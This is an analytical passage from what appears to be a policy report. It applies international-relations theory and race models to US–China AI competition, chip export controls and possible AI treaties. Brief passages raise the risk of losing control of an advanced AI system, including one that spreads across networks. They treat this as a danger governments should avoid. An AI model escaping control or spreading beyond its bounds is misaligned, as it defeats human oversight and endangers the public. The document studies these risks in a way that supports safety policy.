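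This part of the record fits the theory well. The US government accepted lost sales for one of the country's most valuable companies to slow a rival, and it tightened the rules when the rival found a way around them. Snidal's argument about third parties had little force because no other country could supply comparable processors in quantity. The main foreign makers of chipmaking machines were in the Netherlands and Japan, and both governments adopted their own controls in 2023 after American pressure.

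Policy then became less consistent. The Trump administration stopped H20 sales in April 2025, said in July that it would allow them again, and in August arranged to take 15 per cent of the revenue. In December, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much more powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers in return for 25 per cent of the revenue. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained off limits. A January 2026 rule provided for case-by-case licences and capped the volume going to China at half of what American customers bought.

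Few chips reached China at first. Chinese customs officials reportedly told shipping agents in January that the H200 could not enter the country, although Beijing later reportedly approved some purchases with conditions. In late February, Nvidia said that Washington had licensed small amounts for Chinese customers, but that the company had not yet earned any revenue from them and did not know whether China would let the chips in.

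A government focused on relative gains could still choose to sell the H200 to China. Supporters of the sales argued that Chinese developers who used Nvidia's chips and software would give less business to Huawei, so a sale would help China this year but might leave it weaker in five years than a ban would. Opponents thought the extra computing power would help Chinese laboratories immediately, while Beijing would support Huawei whatever Washington did. Both sides wanted to keep America ahead but disagreed about which policy would do it. An official with a given k could therefore support either a ban or a sale, depending on their estimates of V and W.

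That flexibility weakens the theory as an explanation. The 25 per cent cut differs from the side payment in the example because Nvidia pays it. Unless Nvidia raises its prices, the money moves from an American company to the American government without reducing China's gain. Revenue, Nvidia's lobbying and the wish for a trade deal explain that part of the policy better than a fear of falling behind. The limits on volume and the ban on Blackwell chips still fit Grieco's argument, because they are meant to preserve a gap while allowing trade.

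China's reluctance to buy is more surprising. Its developers were short of advanced chips, and the H200 would have helped them. A simple comparison of gains should have led Beijing to accept a sale that many Americans thought favoured China. Beijing apparently worried more about the leverage Washington would have if China depended on American chips.

### When dependence becomes a weapon

Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described that worry in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Global networks of trade, finance and information tend to run through a few hubs, because each new user gains from joining the hub that everyone else uses. A government with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect"). Their examples include SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments. The United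 States used SWIFT's data to trace terrorist financing, and SWIFT later disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure.

The supply chain for advanced chips has a similar structure. American firms dominate the design of AI processors and the software used to lay them out, Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the best processors, and the Dutch company ASML alone supplies the machines that print their finest features. The US government also claims authority over many chips made abroad with American technology, so it can stop a factory in Taiwan from supplying a customer in China.

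China can also restrict supplies that other countries depend on. It has called the American measures a product of a "cold war mentality" and promised to retaliate, as He and Heeks note. In 2023, it began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics. It banned their sale to the United States in December 2024, a day after Washington announced new chip controls. Rare earths gave it more leverage. These metals are used in powerful magnets for cars, missiles and many other products, and China refines about nine-tenths of the world's supply. When Beijing imposed licensing on seven of them in April 2025, during a dispute over tariffs, magnet shortages forced some foreign carmakers to pause production.

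In October 2025, China announced much broader rules. Foreign companies would need its permission to export some goods containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths, and Chinese officials would review applications involving the most advanced chips case by case. After Trump met Xi Jinping at the end of that month, China suspended these rules for a year, and the United States suspended a rule extending its export blacklist to subsidiaries of listed companies. Trump announced the H200 decision less than six weeks later. The timing doesn't prove that he made this concession because of rare earths, but it is consistent with a relationship in which each government can now hurt the other's industry and uses that power in negotiations.

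Mutual dependence can therefore restrain the two powers, at least for a while, but it also gives each a reason to depend less on the other. The United States is paying for mines and refineries outside China, and China is paying for chips that need no American technology. Every use of a chokepoint makes these projects easier to justify, even when they are wasteful. Once they succeed, each government will have less to lose from a quarrel and less ability to coerce the other.

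Cutting off a violator's chips is one of the few penalties in an AI treaty that could hurt a great power, but it works only while the violator depends on chips that other members control. The United States uses its control over chips to stay ahead of China, which gives China a reason to build a supply that no future treaty organisation could cut off. A Chinese government might also see such an organisation's power over chips as American export controls under another name, and demand its own chip factories before signing.

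## Technology races and promises that later power shifts undo

Even if two governments agreed on how to divide the gains from an AI treaty, they would still have to worry about what happens during the negotiations and after signing. Their laboratories keep working while they negotiate, and a laboratory that skips a safety test may finish first. The governments' relative power also keeps changing after they sign, so terms that initially suit both may favor only one by the fifth year.

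### A race in which caution costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple model of the first problem. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, μ. It then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

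A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and success is worth 1 to the winner. If a rival succeeds, a losing team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards that rival. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that gives up a small amount of safety, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But with n teams, it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. It stops cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, which gives

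s = μ/(e × n)

or complete safety if the result is above 1. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 1, each team takes half the possible precautions, and the race ends in disaster half the time. A higher μ makes the race safer, because ability then counts for more and haste for less.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table applies their formulas to a race with μ = 2.

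| What each team knows | Disaster risk: two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 23% | 67% |

In this model, enmity between teams always makes the race more dangerous, and adding teams usually does too. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take large risks, and they rarely win against many competitors.

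A team that learns only its own capability has a reason to gamble if it is weak. If everyone's capability is public, the danger comes from close races, because the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by enmity, e. With e = 1, a leader that is ahead by 0.2 takes only a fifth of the possible precautions. Public information can still be safer than private information when both μ and e are low.

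The United States and China are closest to the bottom row because outsiders can test most of the leading AI models, although neither government knows everything the other country's laboratories have not yet released. The percentages are not forecasts for either country, because nobody can measure μ for AI. The mathematical model is more useful for showing which changes would make a race safer.

### Luck, and rivals that can wait

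In the 2013 model, the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. If k is a state's capability minus its safety, state A beats state B with probability

exp(m × k_A) / [exp(m × k_A) + exp(m × k_B)]

where m measures how decisive a small lead is. A lead of 0.2 gives A a 55 per cent chance of winning when m is 1, 73 per cent when m is 5 and 98 per cent when m is 20.

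When luck matters a lot in a race, cutting corners on safety does little to improve a state's chance of winning, so both states are more careful. Public information about where each state stands then tends to make the race safer than private information, because a state that learns it is far behind competes less. When even a small lead is nearly certain to win, public information makes the race more dangerous, because two states that find themselves level both abandon precautions. In one simulation with high enmity, public information went from safer to more dangerous at an m of about 6, where m measures how much a lead affects the chance of winning.

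Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race of the 1950s as an example of private information. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, hoping the Americans would give up. American officials could not check the claims, believed they were behind and built faster. By 1961, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The example shows how a false belief about a rival can speed up a race, though building more missiles is different from skipping safety tests on a new technology. The atomic bomb is a closer comparison. Physicists in rival countries published important results on fission while a bomb was still a remote prospect, and American scientists began to hide theirs around 1940, as a bomb came to look feasible. Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

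Sharing information about AI capabilities could therefore help early in a race and do harm near its end. Emery-Xu and colleagues also warn that hype about rapid, certain progress can add to the risk, because a government that believes a small lead will be decisive has more reason to cut corners.

The losing side's tests can be dangerous too. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let both states contribute to the risk, each took fewer precautions, because a state's caution slowed only itself but made both states safer. This version suits AI better, since a laboratory in second place also runs powerful systems.

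States in these models choose their precautions once. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022), they can wait to use a technology until they understand it better. A state that is far behind waits because it has little to gain from rushing, and a state that is only moderately hostile to the leader also waits. The danger comes from a hostile state that is behind but capable enough to win by taking a risk. The danger falls if that state catches up. China, a few months behind and short of advanced chips, could fit that description. If so, American policies that keep China slightly behind may be riskier than policies that leave a wide gap or none.

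In an experiment with human players, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) similarly found that participants who were behind chose the "Unsafe" option more often. They also responded to their opponent's previous move, so caution on one side may encourage caution on the other. Players risk much less than governments do, but their choices suggest that the model's account of laggards is plausible.

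Safety research can backfire as well. Stafford and colleagues found that if states are avoiding the riskiest version of a technology, making it safer may persuade them to use it. In an invented example, two states refuse to run a new system with a 30 per cent chance of disaster. Each runs an older one with a 2 per cent chance instead, for a combined risk of about 4 per cent. Researchers then reduce the newer system's risk to 10 per cent. If both states switch to it, the combined risk rises to 19 per cent. More research would eventually bring the combined risk back to its original level, but only by cutting the newer system's risk to 2 per cent.

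Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, modelled a deal to avoid a technology race, in which the lagging state gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The deal is self-enforcing because each side does better by keeping it than by breaking it. But when the rewards of being first are high, it works only for some sizes of the gap between the two states, so it may collapse if the gap changes.

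### Why a promise may not last

Fearon (1995) asked why rational governments ever fight in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. War destroys lives and wealth, so both sides should prefer to divide what they want roughly as a war would have divided it. They may fail to agree because governments keep their strength and resolve secret and have an incentive to exaggerate them. They may also fail because of the commitment problem, in which a state cannot credibly promise today what it will not want to honour later.

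In an invented example, two states divide a prize worth 1 this year and another worth 1 next year. A war this year would decide who gets both prizes and reduce the declining state's payoff by 0.1. The declining state would win with probability 0.7, so it expects 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3 from fighting now.

If the rising state's chance of winning will be 0.8 next year, the declining state could then expect only 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 from a war over the second prize, so the rising state will have no reason to offer more. Even if the rising state gives up all of this year's prize, peace is worth at most 1.1 to the declining state. War now is worth 1.3, so the declining state attacks. If the rising state's chance will be only 0.5, the declining state can insist on 0.4 next year. Peace is then worth up to 1.4, and both states can avoid war. The limit in this example is a chance of 0.6 next year, at which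 peace is worth up to 1.3, the same as war.

A binding contract would solve the problem. The rising state could give the declining state 0.65 each year, or 1.3 over two years, without a war. The rising state would keep 0.7, which is more than the 0.6, minus the costs of war, that it could expect from fighting. But both states already know that next year the rising state will need to give only 0.1. As *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, explains, both would prefer a guarantee to a war, but the guarantee would be worthless once the rising state was dominant.

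The example assumes that war does little damage. If the damage to the declining state exceeded 0.4, that state would be better off at peace even if it expected to get nothing next year. Nuclear weapons raise the damage far above that, so between the United States and China the commitment problem is more likely to prevent an agreement than to start a war. The exception would be a state that expected to lose its ability to retaliate.

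A concession can also create the shift in power that a state fears. Czechoslovakia lost its main fortifications when it ceded its borderlands to Germany in 1938, and it could not defend itself when German troops occupied the rest of the Czech lands the following March. Similarly, if Washington gave China advanced chips in exchange for signing a treaty, the chips would strengthen China in the next negotiation.

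### The leader's fear and the follower's fear

If the United States and China agreed to cap the size of training runs for ten years, American officials might fear that China would use the decade to build chip factories and then leave the treaty once the American advantage had gone. Chinese officials might fear that the cap would hold China in second place while the United States kept more chips, and that the United States could leave first and pull further ahead. Both fears could be reasonable, because nobody knows which way the balance of power would shift.

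Either country might also gain a sudden advantage without breaking the cap. If a laboratory found a training method that needed a tenth of the computing power, it could build a much stronger system within the agreed limit. The other government might learn of this only after the system was in use. It would then have to choose between accepting a weaker position and leaving the treaty to catch up.

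Governments can reduce the danger by keeping each shift in power small. In the two-year example, peace holds if the rise is from 0.3 to 0.5, but not if it is from 0.3 to 0.8. A treaty that officials renew every year, or one that tightens its limits gradually, gives each side less time to fall far behind before it can respond. Both sides also have a reason to keep their word if they hope to cooperate later, but only while each still expects to need the other. A state that thinks its next AI system will give it a decisive advantage has little reason to care about its reputation for keeping promises.

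### Is there a race, and for what?

Writers disagree about what counts as winning an AI race. RAND's essay collection on the AGI race has no single definition of "race", and its editors note that Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre have counted five races between the United States and China. Building AGI first, having the most users, and having the best military systems are different goals, and a country can lead in one while trailing in another.

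The American government's aims were also broader than a race to superintelligence, at least until the end of 2024. According to *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), the dominant view in Washington was that America should preserve a general technological advantage over China. A commission that advises Congress had recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, but the idea had not yet influenced policy much. The Chinese government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 emphasises spreading AI through industry and public services. Neither country's policy rules out an effort to build superintelligence, but there is little public evidence that both governments are racing for it.

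The pressure to cut corners depends on what rival states want from AI. If a country gains mainly from using AI throughout its economy, a rival whose AI systems are six months behind loses little by waiting. Katzke and Futerman make this point about AGI and add that a technology that spreads gradually would probably let other states keep up militarily. In that case, winner-takes-all models of the race would exaggerate the pressure.

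In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) cites half a dozen works that challenge the idea of an AI arms race, but notes that even the critics accept that the perception of competition shapes policy. Companies help create that perception. In 2025, for example, OpenAI warned the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030".

### Would each side stop if the other did?

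Katzke and Futerman argue that a race for superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if it believes the other will. People who think a race is inevitable often treat it instead as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman illustrate the trust dilemma with the payoffs below, which list the American payoff first.

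| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **United States races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China races, the United States gets 1 from racing and 0 from holding back, so it races. If China holds back, the United States gets 10 from holding back and only 2 from racing. Mutual restraint and a race are therefore both stable. The printed table, read in the usual order, gives the 2 to the side that holds back, but the text makes clear that it belongs to the side that races.

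The United States can choose restraint without being certain that China will too. If p is the probability that China holds back, restraint is worth 10p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, so restraint is better whenever p is above one in nine. The threshold is this low because racing while China holds back is worth only 2. If it were worth 9, p would have to be above one half, and if it were worth more than 10, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma.

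So the argument depends on whether winning would be much worse than mutual restraint. Katzke and Futerman start from the assumption behind the case for racing, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage, and argue that the same assumption makes the race extremely dangerous. They do not claim to know what superintelligence would do.

A race to superintelligence could lead to war. To be decisive, superintelligence would have to undermine a rival's nuclear deterrent, so a nuclear power that saw the United States approaching it would have reason to attack American data centres first, perhaps with cyber or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war limited. The United States could avoid this risk if China did not understand what superintelligence would do, but then the two countries would not be racing. It could try to keep its project secret, but one that large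 would be hard to hide. China might also hold off because it expected to win, but that would require a race so close that the United States had no time to spare for safety.

The risk of theft creates a similar problem. If China could steal American research, the American effort would help it keep up, but security good enough to prevent theft would give China more reason to attack. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* likewise argues that commitment problems would contribute to a significant risk of war before one state built superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into a war.

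A country that avoided war might still lose control of its AI system. A sudden jump in capability would leave researchers little time to learn to control it, and competition would draw money and people away from that work. If the country did keep control, the few officials or executives in charge of the system would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. Katzke and Futerman therefore think an American victory could destroy the democracy it was supposed to protect.

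In RAND's collection, James Fearon argues that even a very capable AI could not reliably destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces, because the rival could use decoys, move its weapons and disconnect its systems from networks, and because nobody could test such an attack beforehand. If he is right, China has much less reason to strike first, and the United States has much less to gain from racing. Karl Mueller answers in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe. A government that wrongly thought it was about to lose its deterrent might attack anyway.

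A small suspicion can be enough to start a race, as an example from Katzke and Futerman shows. In it, American officials are 90 per cent sure that they can control superintelligence, and they see a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. They consider Chinese success as bad as a loss of control. They therefore build it, accepting a 10 per cent risk of losing control to avoid a 20 per cent risk of Chinese success. They would hold back if they put the Chinese risk below 10 per cent.

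This example also shows a problem with relying on the trust dilemma for a lasting treaty. If research made American officials 99 per cent sure of keeping control, a risk from China of only 2 per cent would be enough to make them build. Better safety techniques would make racing alone more attractive, and could turn the trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma after both governments had signed. Katzke and Futerman argue that rational states would have little reason to break an agreement, so it would probably need little enforcement. Their argument is persuasive while superintelligence looks uncontrollable, but less so once one side thinks it can control it.

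They are also optimistic about checking compliance. They expect that training superintelligence would require enormous data centres that satellites could spot, and that inspectors could distinguish such a project from ordinary civilian AI. Vaynman and Volpe, whose arms control research they rely on, are more doubtful about AI in general and place it in a "dead zone" where monitoring would expose too many military and economic secrets. The two views are compatible if a treaty covers only the largest projects, but new training methods could make such projects smaller and harder to find.

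Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, also use a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Such models counter the claim that only altruistic governments would stop. But they don't establish whether real governments see the dangers as the models assume. A president who thinks the risk of losing control is tiny would have different incentives from one who thinks it is large.

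### Giving up rules to go faster

Governments can also respond to a race by weakening their own safety rules, which Abiri calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". In 2025, for example, Congress considered but did not pass a ten-year ban on state AI laws. The ban's supporters warned that America would otherwise lose the race to China.

Abiri argues that sacrificing regulation for speed makes sense only if the country gains a lasting lead, if regulation actually slows its developers and if the extra speed improves its security. On the first point, he notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 per cent to 2 per cent in 13 months. Such test scores probably exaggerate how far China caught up, but a lag of four to nine months supports his main point that a country cannot expect to keep a new capability to itself for long. Someone who favours racing could reply that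 the United States might stay six months ahead indefinitely, and that such a lead could matter in a crisis.

His evidence on regulation is mixed. He says clear rules reduce uncertainty and that environmental standards "created Tesla and BYD". But one of the reviews he cites found that environmental regulation generally had small effects on competitiveness, though it could encourage cleaner technology. This suggests well-designed AI rules might slow developers only a little, which is a weaker claim than that the rules speed them up. A few weeks of testing before release would be worth the short delay if it prevented a serious accident, but a licence that took a year to obtain would use up the whole American lead.

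Abiri expects deregulation to leave countries exposed to cyberattacks and disinformation in the near term. Later, he thinks, it would make biological weapons easier to develop and increase the danger of losing control of AGI. Some safety rules would work without foreign cooperation. For example, requiring American companies to guard their models would make it harder for China to steal them. Other rules work less well alone, since a terrorist who can't get help from an American model could download a foreign one. Rivalry is therefore a poor reason to abandon most domestic safety rules, but it remains a serious obstacle to rules that protect people only if both powers adopt them.

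### The case for racing

The best argument for racing is that someone will probably build superintelligence, and a treaty may come too late or fail when power shifts. On this argument, the United States should get far enough ahead that it can be cautious. Leopold Aschenbrenner, quoted by Katzke and Futerman, expects the owners of superintelligence to have "complete dominance over those who don't". In 2024, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a coalition of democracies to use AI for "robust military superiority". Someone who believes that superintelligence will probably be built, and who fears Chinese rule more than an accident, has a coherent reason to race.

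The 2013 model gives this argument some support, since a leader in that model takes more precautions as its lead grows when information is public. But the leader there faces no threat of attack. In Katzke and Futerman's account, a rival has more reason to strike as the American lead grows, and in Stafford and colleagues' account, a rival may respond by taking larger risks. A lead of a few months would also give American developers little time to test a system that was improving quickly. The United States would have to slow down to use its lead for safety, and that might be hard after years of treating every delay as an advantage for China.

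Sarah Kreps makes a different case for speed in RAND's collection, arguing that a faster and more transparent race could reduce miscalculation by shortening the ambiguous period before AGI. Miles Brundage replies in the same volume that competition is already leading companies to cut corners and that the consequences will become more serious as AI improves. Kreps may be right that a long period of uncertainty is dangerous. But the transparency she relies on would help least near the end of a close race. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, that is when two states that can see they are level have the strongest incentive to stop being careful.

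## Why liberals expect partial cooperation among rivals

Most liberal theories of international politics predict that states can cooperate under anarchy, but not that they will form a world state. This cooperation depends on certain conditions, so a liberal could expect the United States and China to agree on how to report AI accidents but not on how fast to build more powerful systems.

The best-developed liberal theory explains how institutions help selfish governments cooperate. Other liberals attribute cooperation to trade, democracy, or groups within each country that want restraint.

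### Cooperation without harmony

The standard account of institutions is *After Hegemony* (1984), by the American political scientist Robert Keohane. He started from the realists' premise that governments are rational and self-interested, and argued that realist pessimism about cooperation does not follow from it.

In *After Hegemony*, Robert Keohane distinguishes cooperation from harmony. In harmony, each government's policy already suits the others, so none has to change. In cooperation, governments adjust policies that conflict, usually by bargaining. American and Chinese companies would be in harmony if each repaired the same flaw in a widely used program for its own reasons. An example of cooperation would be Beijing delaying a model's release by two weeks so that foreign hospitals can repair their systems, and Washington promising to do the same next time. Rivalry alone doesn't show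 that cooperation will fail, since governments with no conflict would have nothing to negotiate.

Keohane accepts that cooperation can be unfair or bad for the world. Some institutions, such as cartels, exist to benefit their members at outsiders' expense. Strong states can also weaken others before bargaining starts. During and just after the Second World War, the United States controlled the size of Britain's financial reserves and increased its control over Middle Eastern oil, which made it harder for Britain to resist American plans for the world economy. The United States could put similar pressure on small countries that need American chips. It has less power over China, so an agreement between the two would have to serve Chinese interests as well.

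### What institutions do

Keohane explains the need for institutions with an example from economics. Soot from a paint factory dirties the washing at a laundry next door. The laundry could move its drying indoors for $20,000, or the factory could stop the soot for $10,000. Even if no court will make the factory pay, the laundry can offer it $15,000 to clean up, and each business ends up $5,000 better off. The economist Ronald Coase used such reasoning to argue that bargaining can solve these problems without a regulator. But he assumed that legal liability is clear, everyone has full information and bargaining costs nothing.

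None of these assumptions holds between states, so two governments can fail to reach a deal that would help both. Suppose criminals use a Chinese model to rob American banks. The two governments would first have to establish which model the criminals used, whether its developer could have prevented the theft and who should pay for better safeguards. They might give up before discussing how much to pay. Institutions provide some of the conditions that these assumptions take for granted.

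Information matters most. Keohane compares governments to people buying used cars. Only the seller knows whether the car is good, so the buyer offers less, and owners of good cars decline to sell. Likewise, if a government proposed a limit on AI training, its rival would wonder whether the proposer had found a method that needed less computing power, and might reject an honest offer as a trick. Car dealers solve this problem with a reputation they don't want to lose, and governments could use shared tests, regular reports or inspectors.

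Institutions also make bargaining easier. Once governments have agreed on a meeting place, a staff and some general rules, discussing each new problem takes less effort. Officials can trade a concession on one issue for a gain on another, which is easier when the same department at home handles both. An AI body that dealt with both accident reports and software flaws could arrange such trades. Trading a limit on AI training for rare earths would be harder, because the deal would involve several departments and at least one of them would lose.

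Finally, institutions make a bad reputation more damaging. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the postwar trade treaty, a discriminatory tariff broke a rule that many countries relied on and gave the injured party a right to retaliate. A government that hid an AI accident from a treaty body would likewise give every other member a reason to doubt its next promise.

This cooperation does not require authority over states. Keohane thinks governments value their autonomy too highly to grant such authority, and he expects them to bend and renegotiate the rules. His theory therefore applies mainly to agreed rules. It could extend to inspection if governments wanted the information, but they would have no reason under it to create a world state.

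Keohane also argues that institutions are easier to maintain than to create, because members want to avoid the effort of building a replacement. According to He and colleagues, liberals think institutions are somewhat independent and can survive the decline of the power that built them. This helps AI governance less than it helps trade, because trade institutions already exist, while a strict AI treaty would still have to be created. Even so, a modest channel for reporting accidents might make a later agreement easier to reach.

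Realists answer that institutions mostly reflect what powerful states already want, as John Mearsheimer argued in the 1990s in *The False Promise of International Institutions*. If he is right, an AI agency could do nothing that Washington or Beijing opposed. But it could be useful without overruling either government. If both wanted to avoid a dangerous race but each distrusted the other, good information might be enough to change what they did.

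The limits of Keohane's evidence are a more serious problem. He expected substantial cooperation among advanced market economies, most of which were American allies when his book was published in 1984, whereas the United States and China are military rivals. He also admits that a government may resist a deal that helps other countries more than its own, an objection Grieco later developed.

### The repeated game

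*Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy* (Axelrod and Keohane 1985) attributes much of the variation in cooperation to three conditions: how far the players' interests overlap, how much they care about later dealings with each other (the "shadow of the future"), and how many players there are. The future matters in a repeated prisoner's dilemma because a player who defects now may lose the other's cooperation later.

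Suppose two states agree to limit AI development, and each can keep the agreement or cheat. If both keep it, each gets a reward, R. If both cheat, each gets a lower payoff, P. If only one cheats, it gets the temptation payoff, T, and the other gets S. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S.

Suppose T is 5, R is 3, P is 1 and S is 0. If the states play only once, each does better by cheating. A state that cheats gets 5 instead of 3 if its rival keeps the agreement, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival also cheats.

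Now suppose they play every year with no fixed end, and each threatens to cheat forever if the other cheats once. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value today of one point next year. A state that keeps the agreement forever expects

R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ)

A state that cheats gets T this year and P every year after that, or

T + δP/(1 − δ)

Keeping the agreement is at least as good if

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

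With these payoffs the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. At a discount factor of 0.9, keeping the agreement is worth 30 and cheating is worth 14, so two selfish states can cooperate without trust or a higher authority.

Permanent retaliation is harsh, and governments rarely threaten it. A milder strategy is tit for tat, in which a player cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last move. Robert Axelrod showed that it does well in many conditions if players value the future enough. It allows a state that cheated to return to cooperation, although a single misread signal can start a long exchange of punishments.

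The result also holds under some secrecy. A state that hides its cheating gets a payoff of 5 each year until the other side finds out. At a discount factor of 0.9, the agreement holds even if cheating stays secret for six years, which is a generous margin for a tariff dispute, but it fails at seven.

### When cheating could win the contest

The game assumes that a state that cheats will still face its rival next year. That assumption might not hold if advanced AI could give its owner a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough for that owner to impose its will on everyone else.

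Suppose that cheating has a chance w of winning the whole contest, and that victory is worth 100 in present value. The cheater still gets 5 this year. With probability w it then gets 100, and otherwise it gets the punishment, which is worth 9. Cheating is now worth

5 + 100w + 9(1 − w) = 14 + 91w

Keeping the agreement is still worth 30, so cooperation fails once w exceeds 16/91, or about 18 per cent. If victory were worth 1,000, a chance of less than 2 per cent would be enough to make cooperation fail.

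Patience helps much less than it did before. Suppose that victory yields about 11.1 a year from next year on, which has a present value of 100 at a discount factor of 0.9. A more patient government values peace more highly, but it also values victory more highly. The threshold stays below 20 per cent however patient both governments become. Reminding leaders of the long term would therefore do little to protect an agreement if they thought cheating could bring outright victory.

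Secrecy also does more damage. If hidden cheating gives a 5 per cent chance of victory each year, three years without detection are enough to make cheating worthwhile, compared with seven in the ordinary game.

These numbers are invented, and the model leaves out a lot. It gives both states the same payoffs and assumes that they know them. It leaves out what happens to the loser, so it doesn't account for each state's fear that the other will cheat first, a fear that makes an agreement less attractive. It also leaves out accidents. If a secret project had a 10 per cent chance of a disaster that reduced its owner's payoff by 100, cheating would be less attractive, and the threshold would rise from about 18 per cent to about 30 per cent.

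The calculation is still useful because it shows where people disagree. Two people can accept the same theory of cooperation and draw opposite conclusions about AI because one thinks w is near zero and the other thinks it is one in four. As with k in Grieco's formula, the answer depends mostly on a forecast of what later AI systems will be able to do.

### Which conditions AI meets

Rival governments' shared interests are clearest where AI threatens both of them. Neither gains when criminals use a model to attack hospitals, or when a developer loses control of a system that spreads across networks. Their interests overlap less on limits to AI development, because a limit that prevents accidents also affects which country leads.

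The United States and China have a reason to cooperate in most of their dealings because they expect those dealings to continue. In ten years they will still trade, compete over Taiwan and own nuclear weapons. AI weakens this reason if leaders expect the contest to end on a known date. In theory, players who know which round is the last will cheat in it, since nobody can punish them afterwards. They then have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Keohane doubts that real people reason this way through a long series of rounds, but a government that expected a decisive AI system in two years would have only a few rounds to reason through.

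Governments can make the prospect of future cooperation a stronger reason to keep their word by dividing a large promise into small ones. For instance, they could agree on accident reports this year, joint tests next year, and a limit on training only after both had worked. Cheating at any stage would then gain a government little and put the later stages at risk.

AI appears to meet the condition of having few players, since two governments have authority over most leading developers. Each can watch the other and respond, which is harder in a group of 150. But Snidal found that worries about relative gains are also strongest between two states. Controlling misuse would require many more governments to act, because anyone can download an open model.

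Axelrod and Keohane add that perceptions are often decisive, and that negotiations on one issue affect negotiations on others. Alexander Wendt went further in *Anarchy is what states make of it* (1992), arguing that anarchy alone doesn't make states enemies, because how they treat one another teaches them what to expect. This idea is hopeful, but it also implies that two governments that have spent years restricting each other's supplies have been learning to expect hostility.

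Links between AI and other issues can help or hurt cooperation. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* quotes Daniel Remler, who took part in the first US–China dialogue on AI, as saying that leaders have to weigh AI against everything else, "from the war in Iran to rare earths". A concession on tariffs could be traded for one on AI, but a dispute over tariffs could also end a useful conversation about AI accidents.

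Regular consultation on AI and rules against dangers that neither side wants therefore meet the conditions for cooperation fairly well. A lasting limit on the most capable systems meets them poorly, unless both governments believe that breaking the limit would not win them the contest.

### Trade and the expectation of trade

Many liberals think trade discourages conflict because both sides would lose business. Realists reply that Britain and Germany traded heavily before 1914 and fought anyway.

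The political scientist Dale Copeland argues that trade can encourage either peace or war, depending on how much trade leaders expect in the future. A country that relies on imports has a reason to keep the peace while it expects them to continue. If it expects to lose them, it has a reason to go to war before it grows weaker. Japan bought most of its oil from the United States until Washington cut off supplies in the summer of 1941, and Japan attacked Pearl Harbor that December.

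In a hypothetical example, a country gains 10 if trade continues and loses 20 if it is suddenly cut off. If the country thinks trade has an 80 per cent chance of continuing, the expected value of depending on it is 8 − 4 = 4. At 60 per cent, the expected value is 6 − 8 = −2, even though the current volume of trade is the same.

For AI, Copeland's theory predicts that China will value restraint more if it expects reliable access to foreign chips, and will move towards independence if it expects controls to tighten. NDTV reports that Beijing has avoided Nvidia's H200 chips to develop its own industry, which fits the second prediction.

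American policy shows that dependence can restrain the stronger side too. According to NDTV, the American AI boom relies on Chinese components for data centres, and Washington fears losing access to rare earths. The Trump administration has held back from sanctioning Chinese companies that it accuses of "distillation" (here, training a model on an American model's outputs without permission). It has also avoided harsher measures against chip smuggling through Southeast Asia.

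This restraint is limited to a trade dispute and sets no rule about how anyone builds AI. The expectations behind it are also fragile, since the truce of late 2025 was for only one year and both governments are trying to depend less on each other. Trade could support an AI agreement if each side promised stable supplies for more than a year. For advanced chips, the US government would have to promise to supply the technology it most wants to withhold.

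### A union of democracies

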